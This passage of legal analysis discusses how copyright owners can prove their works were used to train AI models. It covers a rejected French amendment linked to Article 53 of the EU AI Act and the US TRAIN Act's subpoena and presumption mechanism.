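*Amendement n° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have lifted the presumption from any provider that meets the transparency duties in Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. The committee rejected it, which was the right decision as far as proof is concerned, because the summary a provider publishes of its training content does not list individual works. A provider could publish a correct summary and still have used the claimant's novel.

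The TRAIN Act, which US Senator Peter Welch introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would give copyright owners a more direct route to training records. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work could get a subpoena for records that identify the works it used. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work, though the developer could try to rebut this. A positive membership result would be a reasonable basis for swearing to that belief, even with an uncertain error rate. The result would not be needed after that, because the presumption depends on the developer's failure to comply, and a developer that complied would provide records showing whether it had used the work.
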